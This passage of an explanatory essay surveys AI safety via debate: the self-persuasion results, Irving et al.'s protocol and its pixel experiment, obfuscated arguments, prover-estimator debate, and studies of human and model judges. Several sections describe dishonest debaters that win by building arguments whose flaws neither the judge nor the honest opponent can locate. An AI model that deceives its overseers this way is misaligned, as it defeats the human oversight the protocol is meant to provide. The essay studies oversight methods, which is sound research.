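GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4 percent of the selected arguments and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.7 percent, partly because Llama-3.1-8B refused far more requests. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 13.9 percent, close to an equal share of one in seven, which suggests it is an average writer. Skill is therefore unlikely to explain why its own arguments flipped it 10.2 points more often than other models' arguments did. Of the seven models, it is the best candidate for self-persuasion. However, the comparison used only ten-sentence arguments. Qwen3.5-4B's own arguments flipped it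 72 percent of the time at that length but only 61 or 62 percent when they were shorter, so the advantage might disappear at other lengths.

### Why debate does not need the debaters' own reasons

Debate also relies on how arguments affect someone other than their writer. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

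"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide whether Alice's objection still holds after Bob's reply, and can do so without knowing how she thought of passports or whether they had anything to do with her choice of Alaska.

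A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent has made several points, so debates stay short. The full reason for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but Irving and colleagues expect one line of argument between strong opponents to be evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves are best. They place no restriction on how the debaters work internally.

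"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which the debaters had no reasons to report. A classifier judged which handwritten digit an image showed, but could see only six of its pixels. Two search programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They tried out possible moves and chose pixels by their effect on the judge. The judge was right in 59.4 percent of cases with random pixels and in 88.9 percent after a debate. The pixels were useful evidence even though the programs chose them only to win.

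Two features of the game helped the honest side. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, and the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the judge's accuracy was 74.4 percent. Language models, by contrast, can make false statements, which the honest debater has to refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) discusses the original rule that judges should vote against anyone caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie. The rule rewards true statements whether or not they influenced the debater's own thinking.

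In a debate about the planets, an opponent could answer the Mercury argument by pointing out that a planet's orbit determines the length of its year. A target in *Who Flips?* has no opponent to point this out, so it must find the flaw itself.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail when an argument contains a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are below a very large number. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a half with a wrong count. They keep dividing the disputed range until a single number remains, which the judge can check. The method works only if Bob can tell which half's count is wrong.

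Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that a 2,048-bit number has no prime factors, because it has none below some value X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so at least one of the two statements is false. But the debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

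Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the suspicious form of this argument might expose it, but they found that people could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly adds a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, several of the claims are likely to be false, but the debater does not know which. Even someone with complete access to its thoughts therefore could not find the error there, though they might learn that the debater disbelieves the conclusion.

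Barnes and Christiano rejected the idea of detecting such arguments by how they differ from the debater's real reasons, since honest debaters may also have to give arguments that do not follow their own reasoning. An expert may rely on intuition and specialised concepts, then have to spell everything out in steps that a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly distinguishes between a short computation that an AI can judge and its equivalent in steps that a human can judge, which may be too long for the AI to write out.

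*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol to reduce the problem. One debater divides the question into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be right, so the second debater does not have to identify the false one. Judges can also express low confidence after a confusing debate if they give probabilities, as they did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

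### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate with claims about ten scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, so unless its views were inconsistent, at least one side's speeches defended a position it did not hold.

People still became more accurate after reading a debate, going from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, where only one model argues, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. The debate group started unusually low, so some of its improvement might have occurred anyway. Another group, which later discussed its answers, improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading a debate, but this increase was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

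Results were mixed when weaker language models judged the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent (not a significant change), and small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts from training. They also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to benefit, while the small models may be too weak to assess its arguments.

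When several models judged a debate together, judges in the minority were sometimes more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. The researchers gave each judge a true or false general belief about the topic, then let panels of seven discuss their verdicts. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the correct answer in 16.5 percent of cases, while those with a false belief adopted it in 8.6 percent. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 11.1 percent abandoning the correct answer and 27.8 percent adopting it. The researchers think the result from identical judges could challenge the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But they note that judges may have held the false beliefs more firmly because a system prompt had told them what to believe.
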